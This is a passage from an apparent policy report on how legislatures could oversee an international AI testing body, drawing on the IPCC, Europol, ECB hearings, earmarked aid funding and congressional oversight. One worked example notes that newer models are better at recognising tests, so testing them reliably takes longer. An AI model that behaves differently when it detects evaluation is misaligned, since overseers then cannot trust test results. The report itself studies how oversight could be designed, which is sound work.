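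The IPCC's timing is the reverse of Europol's. Governments decide what the IPCC will cover before the experts spend years on it, and the experts then decide what the evidence shows. At the end, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The IPCC also publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts, with the authors' responses. The first report of the sixth assessment received more than 78,000 comments, and an outsider can look up the response to any of them. A Cypriot legislator could not learn as much from the summary of the 2019 Europol meeting.

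However, government delegates approve IPCC outlines, so a parliament that wanted a chapter on a particular subject would have to persuade its ministry first. Approval also requires consensus, so a few governments can hold up an outline, or it may end up vague enough for everyone to accept. The IPCC can take four years to get from outline to report because it assesses research that others have already published. But an AI body that approved a list of tests in 2026 and ran them in 2030 would be testing models that hardly anyone still used.

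### Which choices legislators can make

An AI body could follow the IPCC's order of decisions without adopting its timetable. Legislators would comment on what the testing should cover before specialists chose the tests. This would apply the central-bank division between aims and means to each part of the programme.

| Subject | For legislators | For specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Share of testing time for each risk | Time each test needs, and which tests to combine |
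| People | Populations whose safety and treatment the tests must consider | Number of people or prompts to sample from each |
| Coverage | Fewest models to test for each risk | Test design |
| Results | Whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse | Pass mark that reflects this |

Requiring a share of effort and requiring minimum coverage have different effects when a test becomes harder. The invented body from earlier has 120 tester-months a year and needs 8 of them to test one model for loss of control. If legislators reserve 30% of its time for that risk, it has 36 tester-months, enough to test four models.

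Suppose newer models are better at recognising tests, so reliably testing one now takes 12 tester-months. The same share then covers only three models. A minimum of four would take 48 tester-months, and the extra 12 would have to come from testing for other risks. If a better method instead cut the time to 6 tester-months per model, the share would cover six models, while a minimum of four would free 12 tester-months for other work.

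A committee that mainly fears missing a dangerous model should therefore ask for minimum coverage. If it is more worried that one risk will take testing time from the others, shares of that time suit it better. A committee can also set a low minimum for every risk and divide the remaining time by shares. Testing three models for all four risks would take 81 of the 120 tester-months and leave 39 to divide.

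Legislators can also help choose which populations to study. They might want to know whether a model gives worse medical advice in some languages than in others. The choice of languages depends on whose treatment matters to the body's members, and a legislator from Kenya may well choose differently from one from Iceland. Statisticians can then calculate how many prompts are needed. Estimating the rate of unsafe advice to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 385 randomly chosen prompts per language, or up to 1,925 for five languages.

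If legislators add five more languages but no more testing time, each language gets about 192 prompts and the margin of error grows to roughly seven points. The body could then miss a difference between languages that it would have found before. Legislators may still prefer wider coverage, but they should know this before they decide. The secretariat would get more useful comments by sending them two or three possible programmes, with the testing time and margin of error for each, than by sending a finished draft. It could do this without revealing the test questions, which developers could use to prepare their models.

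Some choices are harder to divide. A secretariat that wants to avoid studying a risk can exaggerate how long the tests would take, and legislators would need their own specialists to spot the exaggeration. The advisory forum for Europol's scrutiny group is meant to give legislators such expertise on fundamental rights. Its ten members work unpaid and give advice only on request, in writing, at least four weeks before a meeting. Checking estimates for AI tests would probably require people with more time, including some who had run such tests.

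### How quickly a list of tests ages

Even if legislators could judge individual tests, a list of them would not stay useful for long. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, gives an idea of how quickly tests can become outdated, although it doesn't measure danger. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

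Suppose an AI body with Europol's calendar had endorsed a draft programme in late March 2026 that included ARC-AGI-3 because no model could do it. Legislators would have debated the draft 280 days later, in early January 2027. By then a model would already have achieved a perfect score, and the programme's first year would not yet have begun.

When the test launched, it also couldn't distinguish between frontier models, because they all failed. A test is most informative while some models pass and others fail, and that period may be shorter than the time a board needs to approve a work programme.

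The two November scores also show why legislators should be careful with pass marks. If legislators had required extra checks for any model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed them based on its score with the adapted setup but not its score with the standard one. Someone has to decide whether the body should test what a model can do with help designed for it or under the same conditions as its competitors. Testing with tailored help is often more relevant for dangerous abilities, because a capable attacker would also adapt the setup. A specialist can explain this to legislators, but would have to do so again whenever the methods changed.

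A yearly programme, like a founding text, would last longer if it described what to find out, such as whether models can solve unfamiliar problems without being told the rules. When the staff replace a test, they should run the old and new ones side by side for a while. Otherwise, if scores dropped, they might not know whether models had become safer or the new test was just harder.

### Annual, rolling and reserve-based programmes

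How often legislators should comment depends on how the programme can change. Under an annual programme, the board settles all of a year's testing in advance. A rolling programme covers an equally long period, but the board revises it at short intervals and adds a new period at the end. Under a reserve-based programme, the board leaves part of the body's capacity free for unforeseen dangers. Europol's three-year plan is a slow rolling programme, because the board replaces it every year with one that extends a year further.

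Suppose researchers discover a new danger on 15 March, and the hypothetical body, which has ten testers, needs 8 tester-months to examine one model for it. In the rolling version, the board revises the programme every quarter and settles each quarter's tests a month before the quarter starts. The reserve is two testers.

| Programme | Work on the new danger can start | Legislators comment | Main weakness |
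|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 1 January, after nine and a half months | Once a year | Slow to respond |
| Rolling, revised quarterly | 1 July, after three and a half months | Up to four times a year | Constant consultation |
| Annual with a reserve | At once, by two testers | Once a year, on the size and rules of the reserve | Limited capacity |

The rolling programme responds six months sooner than the annual one, but it requires a lot from legislators. A scrutiny group like Europol's, which meets twice a year, would miss half of the revisions. It could leave them to a smaller subgroup, as the rules of Europol's group already allow, or comment only on revisions that moved a large share of the testing time from one risk to another.

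The reserve is fastest, but two testers need four months for 8 tester-months of work. To finish in one month, the body would have to take six more people off other tests. The rules for the reserve therefore need to cover both how much capacity to keep free and which work the director may interrupt.

The body also cannot save unused staff time as it can save money. If the two reserve testers waited for an emergency that never came, the body would lose 24 tester-months a year, enough to test three models for loss of control. They should instead do useful work that they can put down at short notice, such as repeating old tests on new models.

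An annual programme with a reserve and quarterly changes to individual tests seems the most practical for a body that faces both slow-moving disagreements about priorities and sudden changes in models. Legislators would comment once a year on shares, populations and minimum coverage, and specialists would change the tests without consulting legislators each time. The secretariat could send out costed options in March and collect comments by May, before the board endorsed a draft in June. It would send a reply to each comment along with the draft, and parliaments would then have several months to question their ministers before a vote in November.

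Europol's consultations with the data protection supervisor suggest how to handle emergencies. Ebner complained that the technology can change before consultation on a new AI tool is finished. The supervisor answered that the office had never exceeded its ten-week limit and that faster procedures exist for urgent cases. In those cases, Europol may start processing data before the supervisor has given an opinion, while its own data protection officer supervises the work. Similarly, an AI body's director could use the reserve at once and notify legislators the same day. If the work was still going on after ten weeks, the board would have to vote on whether to continue it, and would see any comments from legislators before voting.

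## Control through funding and its effect on performance

The parliamentary group that scrutinises Europol can comment on its work programme but can't fund a different one. Legislators who vote on a testing body's budget have more influence, because the body can't run tests that nobody funds. They can attach conditions to the money before the body spends it, and some can examine the accounts afterwards and refuse to approve them.

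### Appropriations and contributions

An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend public money, and it can be very specific. According to Federal Budget IQ, negotiators in Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at the standards agency NIST for the 2026 financial year, and "up to" $10 million for expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI, the American testing institute. These minimum and maximum amounts are like the limits in the theory of discretion. Although this was meant as control in advance, the negotiators announced their agreement in January 2026, three months after the financial year began.

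The British House of Commons has much less control over the details of spending. It votes on the spending of whole departments and can't propose an increase. It last rejected a government request in 1919, when it refused to fund a bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute therefore reflects ministers' choices far more than Parliament's.

Governments fund international organisations mainly through assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions are compulsory shares set by an agreed formula. Linnér and Reinsberg (2026) explain in *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* that the UN Charter lets the General Assembly approve the budget and divide the expenses among the members. A parliament that pays an assessed contribution has no say in how the organisation uses it, beyond its delegate's vote. Donors often earmark voluntary contributions,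 which means they specify the purpose.

Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half of the resources of international development organisations in 2020, as Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) calculate in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*. One reason they give is that parliaments, auditors and evaluators were questioning governments more closely about aid. A minister can't trace a particular dollar once it has entered a pooled fund, but can point to the results of an earmarked project. Demands to review how aid had been spent thus encouraged governments to take more control of it in advance.

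An earmark may change less than the donor expects. Suppose the board of the invented testing body plans to spend 40 of its 120 tester-months on loss of control, enough to test five models. A donor then pays for 24 more tester-months on that risk. The board can move 24 of its own tester-months to other risks, and the body still tests only five models for loss of control. To increase that testing, the donor has to pay for more than the 40 tester-months the board had planned, or insist that the board keep its original plan, in which case the body tests eight models.

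### Withholding

Legislatures can also refuse to pay what their country owes. The US Congress has threatened World Bank funding to back its instructions there, and it has withheld UN dues several times. A 1985 law named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum limited American payments to 20% of the UN's budget, below the 25% the United States owed, until members' votes on the budget were proportional to their payments. The General Assembly never agreed to that, but in December 1986 it endorsed a procedure for settling budgets by consensus, which gave large payers more influence. In 1999 Congress offered $926 million towards the country's unpaid dues on several conditions, including a lower American share. A year later the Assembly cut the share from 25% to 22%.

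Withholding funds failed at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Laws from 1990 and 1994 required the United States to stop funding any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member. UNESCO's members admitted Palestine in 2011 knowing this, and lost US funding worth 22% of the budget. Palestine remained a member, and the United States lost its vote two years later for not paying. The threat was credible because the law left the president no choice, but the other members cared more about the decision than about the money.

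The two successes concerned money and budget procedure, on which the other members could compromise without abandoning a principle. They also involved the UN's largest contributor. A parliament that provided 2% of an AI body's budget would have little to bargain with.

Smaller members can leave instead. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2023) mention in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* that Australia left the UN's industrial development agency in 1988 and rejoined in 1992, when the agency could show that reforms were under way. Australia's departure may have helped bring about the reforms, but other members may have wanted them too.

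Withholding money is also an imprecise way to change priorities, because the body decides what to cut. If a parliament withholds 10% of the testing body's money because the body neglects testing for loss of control, the body loses 12 tester-months. It could respond by dropping the one loss-of-control test it had planned.

### Refusing to approve the accounts

The European Parliament reviews spending through budget discharge, its formal approval of how an EU institution or agency has carried out its budget. The European Court of Auditors first examines the accounts, and the Council makes a recommendation. Parliament normally votes in the spring of the second year after the spending.

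Parliament's best-known refusal to discharge an agency's budget concerned Frontex, which helps EU countries guard their external borders. In October 2022 Parliament refused to discharge the agency's 2020 budget, by 345 votes to 284. The EU's anti-fraud office had found serious misconduct by senior managers, and members objected that Frontex had not protected the rights of migrants whom Greek authorities were accused of pushing back at the border. The vote came more than 21 months after the end of 2020, and Frontex's director, Fabrice Leggeri, had already resigned in April 2022.

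A refusal by Parliament carries no automatic financial penalty, and Frontex's budget grew the following year. The refusal embarrassed the agency and strengthened the case for reform, but the anti-fraud investigation contributed more to the director's departure.

A year earlier, Parliament had used the same procedure to influence the agency's future work. When it approved the 2019 accounts in October 2021, it asked for a freeze on about €90 million, or 12%, of Frontex's 2022 budget until the agency met several conditions, including hiring 20 missing fundamental rights monitors. Such conditions give managers clearer direction than a refusal of discharge, which mainly condemns what they have already done.

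The effect of refusing to discharge a budget depends on the European Parliament's other powers over the body. In December 1998 Parliament refused to discharge the European Commission's 1996 budget. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, which resigned three months later, after independent experts had reported on fraud and favouritism. Parliament has also refused discharge to the Council, which it can't dismiss, for every year's budget since 2009 in a dispute over access to information, with little effect.

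A global AI body would fall outside this procedure. Parliament could withhold discharge from the Commission over the EU's contribution to the body, but the body's director would not need Parliament's approval. The procedure would also be too slow for the work, since Parliament would vote in spring 2029 on money that testers had spent in 2027.

### The largest payer

The two leading government testers of frontier models have very different budgets. The British institute has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. CAISI has $11.0 million, and the request for 2027 is $28.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The table converts pounds to dollars at the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

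| Institute | Yearly budget | In dollars | Multiple of CAISI's current budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, current | $11.0 million | $11.0 million | 1 |
| CAISI, requested for 2027 | $28.0 million | $28.0 million | 2.5 |
| AI Security Institute | £66 million | $89 million | 8 |

The gap may not narrow much. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million in October 2026. Spread evenly over three years, that would raise the institute's yearly budget to about £106 million, or $142 million, five times the American request.

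Suppose both governments put sums of this size into an international AI body with 20 members. Each member pays an assessed contribution of $5 million, which gives the body $100 million in unearmarked core funding. Britain adds $89 million for purposes it chooses, and the United States adds $11 million on the same terms. Both countries still have one vote each out of 20 on how the body uses the core funding. But Britain alone chooses the purpose of 44.5% of the total $200 million budget, while the United States chooses the purpose of 5.5%.

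The board could offset some of this by moving its core funding to other risks, as in the earlier example, but not when an earmark is for work it would never have paid for, such as tests in a field that only one donor cares about.

A testing body needs access to models as well as money. The Trump administration showed that it could block foreign testers' access to American models, so a government with a small testing budget may still have more power over the body than its largest donor. Companies can also contribute. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry association techUK, lists a British biosecurity initiative with £165 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an international body accepted similar help, the companies whose models it tested would be among its largest contributors, and no legislature would have voted on their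 contribution.

### Earmarked aid projects

Heinzel and colleagues asked whether this kind of control harms the work. They examined 7,571 projects that five development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, including 6,246 from the World Bank. Each organisation's evaluators had rated how well its staff did their part, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 6. They compared projects that had any earmarked money with those that had none, adjusting for country, sector and year of approval.

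The earmarked projects scored about 0.06 points lower, a small gap on a scale with a five-point range. The difference in supervision costs was much larger. In data on 3,093 World Bank projects, the Bank spent about 1.5 times as much on supervising the earmarked ones, though supervision is a small part of a project's cost.

The researchers attribute both differences to extra reporting and fundraising, but they did not measure how much time staff spent on either. Donors might also earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. To account for this, the researchers used a second method, based on how common earmarking was among different types of loan, which raised the estimated loss in ratings to 0.47 points. But it also implies that earmarked projects cost 21 times as much to supervise, which is hard to believe. The margin of error was very wide, so the method does little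 to establish the size of either effect.

The lower ratings were statistically clear at only two of the five organisations, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At one of the others, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, though this could be due to chance. Earmarking did not reliably predict whether projects achieved their objectives. Ratings did not fall when donors paid for part of a project directly, which involves less paperwork, although costs still seemed to rise.

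Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found a similar split when they compared whole organisations. Their main analysis covered the 46 assessments with enough data, out of 64 that a network of donor governments had made of 32 organisations. An organisation whose share of earmarked funding was 30 percentage points higher scored about 0.4 points lower on internal processes such as planning and monitoring, more than a third of a standard deviation, but no worse on results. The International Organization for Migration, for instance, relies heavily on earmarked money and came near the bottom for processes but near the top for results.

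Donors may have earmarked their money because an organisation was badly run. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya think this less likely, since reforms need flexible money and donors often abandon organisations they consider poor performers. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya also had few assessments to work with, so they may have missed a real effect on results. The two studies provide better evidence that earmarking makes organisations harder to run than that it makes their work less useful.

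### Field judgment in aid

Dan Honig's *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2019) deals with political pressure more broadly. Honig argues that aid agencies with insecure political support try to protect themselves by setting numerical targets at headquarters and demanding reports on them, which leaves field staff less freedom to respond to what they see.

Honig assembled ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies and scored the agencies on how much autonomy they gave their staff. Projects generally did worse in fragile countries, where governments are weak and conditions change unpredictably, than in stable ones. The gap was smaller for agencies that left more decisions to field staff. Honig also compared projects by the American and British aid agencies in Liberia and South Africa to see how the two managed similar work.

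Nine agencies is a small sample, even if they ran many projects. Those that trusted field staff may also have hired better people or chosen different kinds of projects in fragile countries. Comparing each agency's record across countries partly solves this problem, because an agency with lenient evaluators is probably lenient everywhere. But it can't account for differences that matter only in fragile countries, such as more experienced local staff.

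Honig recommends autonomy only for some kinds of work. Targets can work well when conditions are predictable and outsiders can easily check the product, as with a road. They do more damage when staff have to change their plans or when the important results are hard to count.

### Autonomy from governments

In his account of delegation, Vaubel treats the staff of international organisations as the most likely source of problems. Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), blames governments instead. Lall argues that governments have reason to pursue common aims before they create an organisation, but that once it exists, each is tempted to use it for its own ends. Organisations that can resist this pressure should therefore perform better.

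Lall tested the idea on 53 organisations, using performance ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. To measure autonomy in practice, Lall surveyed the organisations' heads on whether staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the board's agenda, and whether the board voted by majority. The measure also included the shares of income from non-state donors and from the organisation's own earnings. Lall then measured formal autonomy with the same six items, based on each organisation's written rules.

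Organisations with more autonomy in practice had better performance ratings, and the link was statistically strong in five of six analyses. Formal autonomy did not predict performance in any of the six. The two kinds of autonomy were weakly correlated (0.35), so an organisation's statute is a weak indicator of how freely its staff work.

Lall compared organisations at one point in time, so the cause could run the other way, with governments leaving an organisation alone because it performs well. The heads who described their autonomy may also have overstated it. Donor governments produced the ratings, but the ratings agreed reasonably well with one another and with surveys that included people in developing countries, so bias towards any single donor's interests is unlikely to explain the result.

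An organisation can have autonomy in Lall's sense even when most of its funding is earmarked. The World Food Programme, which delivers emergency food aid, had the eighth-highest average rating among 50 organisations that the British government, the Australian government or both had assessed. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya report that 91.9% of its funding is earmarked. The Food and Agriculture Organization has a similar membership, board and number of staff, but its rating was the fifth lowest. An organisation can evidently do well when donors choose the purpose of most of its money, perhaps because donors and staff want the same thing, as few of them dispute that people should be fed in an emergency.

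### What staff prefer

Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2026) tested whether staff dislike earmarking, given how much extra work it creates. In a survey experiment, summarised in *UN Staff Prefer Earmarked Funds for Their Own Work*, they showed staff at six UN organisations randomly chosen descriptions of earmarking arrangements and asked how desirable each one was.

Staff clearly preferred earmarks that supported their own area of work. The type of earmark did not change how much money they thought their organisation should have or how much they expected it to charge donors for overheads. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, differences between the respondents can't easily explain the preference. But the questions were hypothetical, and people who answer a survey may differ from their colleagues. The experiment also did not measure how well anyone worked.

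Reviewers have reason to be careful about whom they ask about the effects of earmarked funding. The head of an AI body's biology team might welcome a parliament's earmark for biological tests, while the director might object that it ties up the budget. Either view could reflect the speaker's own position more than the earmark's effect on public safety.

### Donors and legislatures

Most of this evidence concerns donors, which are usually ministries or aid agencies. The legislature that funds a donor may have no part in writing the earmark. If parliament approves a lump sum for "international AI safety" and the ministry then assigns it all to cyberattack tests, the ministry has set the priorities. Evidence that donors' earmarks raise costs therefore doesn't show that parliamentary control raises them.

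Ministers who expect hard questions in parliament have reason to demand detailed reports from the organisations they fund. Honig's study comes closest to measuring this link between parliamentary scrutiny and funders' demands, since political support for an aid agency depends partly on legislators. But the study's autonomy score describes how an agency manages its staff, and a legislature is only one possible cause of tight management.

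When legislators write earmarks themselves, they often have their own constituencies in mind. Congress directed $663.2 million of NIST's $1,847.1 million for 2026 to projects chosen by its members, including outside construction (Gates and Szakal). That was about 60 times CAISI's budget. Such projects may be worthwhile, but they also have local supporters, which a test for loss of control lacks. Legislators could easily neglect an international AI body's budget, leaving the ministry to control it by default.

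### From aid projects to AI tests

The finding about administrative work probably carries over to AI testing, because the amount of this work depends more on the number of donors and their demands than on the subject. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite a UN review that counted 3,000 reports the World Health Organization prepared for individual donors in 2016, about eight a day. If twelve donors each asked the invented testing body for a quarterly report that takes a tester three working days, the reports would take 144 days a year. That is about 7 tester-months, compared with 5 for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A single quarterly report shared by all donors would take 12 days a year.

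The size of the loss in aid ratings can't be used to estimate the loss at an AI body. A gap of 0.06 points on an aid evaluator's scale has no obvious equivalent in a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. Aid evaluators can also visit a clinic and count its patients, whereas outsiders may not find out that an AI body missed a model's dangerous ability until someone uses it.

Honig's warning about targets is especially relevant here because legislators who can't judge the quality of tests may ask how many the body ran. Under the three feasible plans in the earlier example, the body would run 25 tests if it gave every model the two quickest and spent the remaining time on one biological test, 16 if it covered all four risks, and 12 if it tested only for biological misuse. Paying per test would favour the first plan, which includes no tests for loss of control. A parliament could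 reduce the problem by paying for coverage of particular risks, but staff could still meet that target with shallow tests.

Frontier models also change quickly, much like conditions in Honig's fragile countries, so testers probably benefit from similar freedom. Emergency aid provides some support for this: organisations with flexible multi-year funding could redirect work towards health and hygiene during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to sources that Reinsberg and Siauwijaya cite. The comparison with aid is limited because Honig's field staff knew things about a village that headquarters could not see, whereas testers in different countries can often run the same test on the same model and compare results. Outside specialists with access to the model can therefore check a tester's judgment more easily than that of an aid worker in rural Liberia.

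Lall's results apply only in part to an international AI body. He found that organisations doing technically complex work tend to have more autonomy, because governments struggle to propose alternatives or to see whom a policy will favour. This should help testers defend their methods, but it protects their priorities less, because a minister needs no technical training to order an institute to stop working on bias. Income from non-state donors also raises an organisation's autonomy score in Lall's index. At an AI body, much of that income might come from frontier developers, which would make the body less dependent on governments but more dependent on the companies it tests.

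Daugirdas (2021), in *Funding Global Governance*, argues that earmarked money is particularly risky for organisations that set standards or evaluate their own members. An AI body would set standards for developers and, in effect, judge how well its members' authorities supervised them. According to Gates and Szakal, CAISI's 2027 budget request covers testing, promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, and analysing advanced Chinese models. These aims are reasonable for a national institute, but if an international body accepted money on the same terms, Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust its results, even if every test was sound.

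Broad earmarks would probably do less harm than narrow ones. A parliament could fund work on loss of control for three years, let the testers choose the methods and accept the same report as everyone else, while still knowing what its money was for. None of these studies compared broad and narrow earmarks at a testing body, so the case for broad ones rests on the likely burden of paperwork and on how quickly tests become outdated.

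A body most needs core funding for the reserve it uses to respond to new dangers. If earmarks covered 91.9% of the invented body's budget, as they do at the World Food Programme, its director could freely reassign fewer than 10 of the 120 tester-months, enough to test one model for loss of control.

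## Reviewing reports, hearings and audits

A testing body needs flexible funding to deal with new dangers, and that funding gives its director more choices, most of which legislators can judge only afterwards. In a review, the body reports what it did, legislators question someone about the report and reach a finding, the body or a minister replies, and ideally something changes as a result. A review can fail at any of these steps. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is a good test case because nearly all of the European Parliament's influence over it has to come from later review. Parliament can't instruct the ECB and doesn't vote on its budget.

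### A bank that may not take instructions

Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the European Central Bank (ECB) from taking instructions from EU institutions or national governments. Such rules usually exist because lower interest rates tend to raise employment quickly and prices later, so a government facing an election would gain from a rate cut that raised inflation only after the vote. If firms and workers expected this, they would raise prices and wages in advance, and the country could get the inflation without the extra jobs. The ECB (2024) describes its accountability, mainly to the European Parliament, as the counterweight to this independence.

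An AI body would have a similar reason to refuse some instructions, because a government might want a lenient result for its country's leading developer just before a product launch. This is a stronger argument for independence in judging a model than for independence in choosing which risks to test.

The ECB's treaty makes price stability the main goal, but the bank defined that as 2% inflation. The European Parliament therefore judges the bank against a target the bank chose, whereas in Britain the finance minister sets the target.

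The EU treaty requires the European Central Bank to present an annual report to the European Parliament. *Oversight, Accountability, or Influence?* (Kreppel and Tomasi, 2025) describes how Parliament added four hearings a year by writing them into its own rules of procedure. The bank's president has little formal obligation to attend but has come to almost every hearing since 1999. A parliament can apparently create a regular forum without changing a treaty, as long as the head of the body is willing to appear.

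### What legislators ask the bank

Kreppel and Tomasi classified 2,258 questions from the hearings between March 2005 and February 2024. In half of them, legislators asked what the bank was doing or planned to do. In about 26%, they asked why it had acted or failed to act, and in about 18%, they suggested what the bank or someone else should do. The rest had little to do with the bank's work. Only the "why" questions were clearly requests for justification, which is central to accountability in Bovens's sense.

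Questions of this kind became more common over time. The odds of asking one were about three times as high for members of far-left and far-right groups as for other members. Many of these members oppose the bank on principle, so some of the toughest questioners were also among the least likely to win majority support for a finding.

What legislators ask about often depends on politics at home. Ferrara, Masciandaro and colleagues (2022) found in *Political voice on monetary policy* that members of the European Parliament from countries with higher unemployment paid less attention to the European Central Bank's primary goal. *Ideology and monetary policy* (2022) examined more than 1,900 speeches from the hearings of 1999 to 2019. Members' tone towards the bank was more closely tied to their party's attitude to European integration than to its left-right position. Hearings on an AI body could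 similarly turn into arguments about international organisations, leaving little time for the tests.

Many writers have recommended the US Congress as a better model than the European Parliament. Akbik (2025), in *Is the grass really greener on the other side?*, checked this by comparing 1,014 questions put to the ECB and the Federal Reserve between March 2020 and March 2022, when both central banks were responding to the pandemic with similar policies. A two-hour hearing contained 29 questions on average for the ECB and 96 in the Senate. That leaves about four minutes for each question and answer in the European Parliament and a minute and a quarter in the Senate, before subtracting time for opening statements.

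American legislators followed up far more often, but mostly to get information. European legislators more often asked the European Central Bank to justify a decision or change course, and Akbik concludes that the bank faced a higher standard of accountability. The comparison leaves out special hearings on the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, where senators may have asked harder questions.

Counting types of question can also understate what a factual question achieves. In one Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked whether jobs were returning at the same rate for Black and white Americans. After a few more short questions, the Federal Reserve's chair acknowledged that Black unemployment had risen while white unemployment had fallen. A committee reviewing AI tests could similarly ask, "How many of the planned loss-of-control tests did you finish?" and would then need to ask why any were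 left unfinished.

### From an answer to a consequence

The ECB's hearings produce answers, but the later steps are weaker.

| Step | At the ECB | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Annual report and the president's opening statement | The bank chooses what to emphasise |
| Hearing | Four a year | Many subjects and few follow-up questions |
| Finding | Parliament's yearly resolution on the annual report | It can come long after the decisions |
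| Reply | Answers at hearings and in writing | The bank can explain itself without changing anything |
| Consequence | Mostly publicity | Parliament can't dismiss the president or change the mandate |

Europol's scrutiny group has never adopted conclusions. The European Parliament's yearly resolution has the advantage of giving the European Central Bank an agreed text to answer, but Parliament can do little if it dislikes the answer. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the bank's executive board, at the bank's own request, and every member state must agree to change the bank's mandate. Parliament voted against Yves Mersch's appointment to the board in 2012, but governments appointed him anyway.

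None of these studies measured whether questions changed the bank's decisions. Kreppel and Tomasi quote Mario Draghi, then the bank's president, as saying in 2016 that the hearings contributed to monetary policy, but a president has little reason to tell legislators otherwise.

The hearings may have influenced the bank's climate policy. Most of the demands for change that Akbik found were about climate, and in July 2021 the bank adopted a plan to take climate change into account in its monetary policy. Members of Parliament had pressed for this, but so had campaigners, and the bank's new president, Christine Lagarde, already favoured it. The timing therefore can't show how much the hearings contributed.

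### Whether hearings change agencies' conduct

To find out whether oversight works, researchers need to measure an agency's conduct before and after it. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, used improper payments by American agencies, such as unemployment benefits paid to fraudsters or medical bills paid without the required paperwork. Agencies estimate these by checking samples of their past payments. Both parties want fewer improper payments, so if oversight doesn't reduce them, conflicting instructions from the parties are unlikely to be the reason.

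Ban and Hill compared agencies before and after their officials testified about improper payments, allowing for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in a given year. After a hearing, an agency's rate of improper payments fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year, or about 0.17 points when they compared individual programmes. At 0.1 points a year, an agency starting at the 2021 average of 5.9% would need 44 years to reach 1.5%, one of the levels that American law treats as significant.

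The estimate depends on the method. When Ban and Hill compared average rates before and after hearings, without assuming a steady yearly decline, the drop was 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 2021 average. A newer method, which avoids comparing agencies that have just had a hearing with those that had one earlier, showed no substantial effect, but the margin of error was wide. Committees also don't choose witnesses at random, although earlier changes in payment rates did not predict which agencies they would call.

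Congress held 80 hearings on improper payments between the 2003 and 2021 financial years, yet the average improper payment rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021. Some of the increase may reflect changes in which programmes had to report. New laws, presidential orders and instructions in committee reports did no better, with small or inconsistent effects.

After a hearing, reported improper payments tended to rise before they fell. Ban and Hill think this happened because agencies were looking harder for errors, not making more of them. Similarly, if a committee asked an AI body to recheck old results and the number of known errors doubled, the body's testing might have improved. If legislators punished it for the higher number, its staff would learn to stop looking for errors.

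Hearings may matter more when they lead to a law or embarrass a government, but hearings about improper payments rarely do either. Their timing also depends on elections. MacDonald and McGrath found a burst of hearings when one party regains control of both Congress and the presidency, because committees can then work with friendly officials to undo earlier policies. A new government might review its predecessor's instructions to an AI body in the same way. But an election in one country would not replace the body's staff or the other members' delegates, so the new government would have fewer ways to act on its review.

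### Regaining control after an organisation has drifted

The World Bank is probably the best-known international organisation over which governments have regained some control. In 1985 it agreed to lend India money for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river, which would displace tens of thousands of people. Protests led the Bank to commission an independent review, which found in 1992 that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment. India gave up the rest of the loan the following year.

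Campaigners then took the case to donor governments and the US Congress, where a House subcommittee linked new funding to reform. In September 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel. People who believe a Bank project has harmed them can ask the panel to check whether the Bank broke its own rules. If the board approves an investigation, the panel reports its findings, the Bank's management replies with a plan, and the board decides what to do. The panel can't stop a project or award compensation, but it lets outsiders start a review whose procedure includes a reply from management.

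Political scientists Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney argued in 2003 that governments had brought the World Bank closer to their environmental aims once enough powerful members agreed on reform. Tamar Gutner replied that the Bank's practice still lagged behind its new policies. Both could be right, since it is easier to check that an organisation has adopted a rule than to check that its staff follow it.

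Andonova (2025), in *The scope of accountability of international organisations*, treats the Inspection Panel as a case of powerful states using their influence to let more people demand answers. The article asks to whom an organisation is accountable, for what and by which means, and proposes that the answers depend mainly on three conditions:

- Power: a few strong members can make an organisation answer to them, but often at the expense of weaker members and the people its work affects. They can also use their power to widen access.
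- Structure: several oversight forums, or offices in many countries, let more people ask questions. They also make it easier to shift blame, and may leave nobody clearly responsible.
- Salience, or public attention: a scandal brings in more critics, but lasting change still depends on governments acting together.

These are theoretical propositions illustrated with cases, so they don't establish how strong each condition is, but they suggest what could go wrong at an AI body. The United States might get detailed answers because it influences access to American models, while a country with no frontier developer might get only the public report. After a widely reported failure, every parliament might hold a hearing and the board could still do nothing. Andonova uses the term "principal drift" for overseers who fail to act or who only move money elsewhere.

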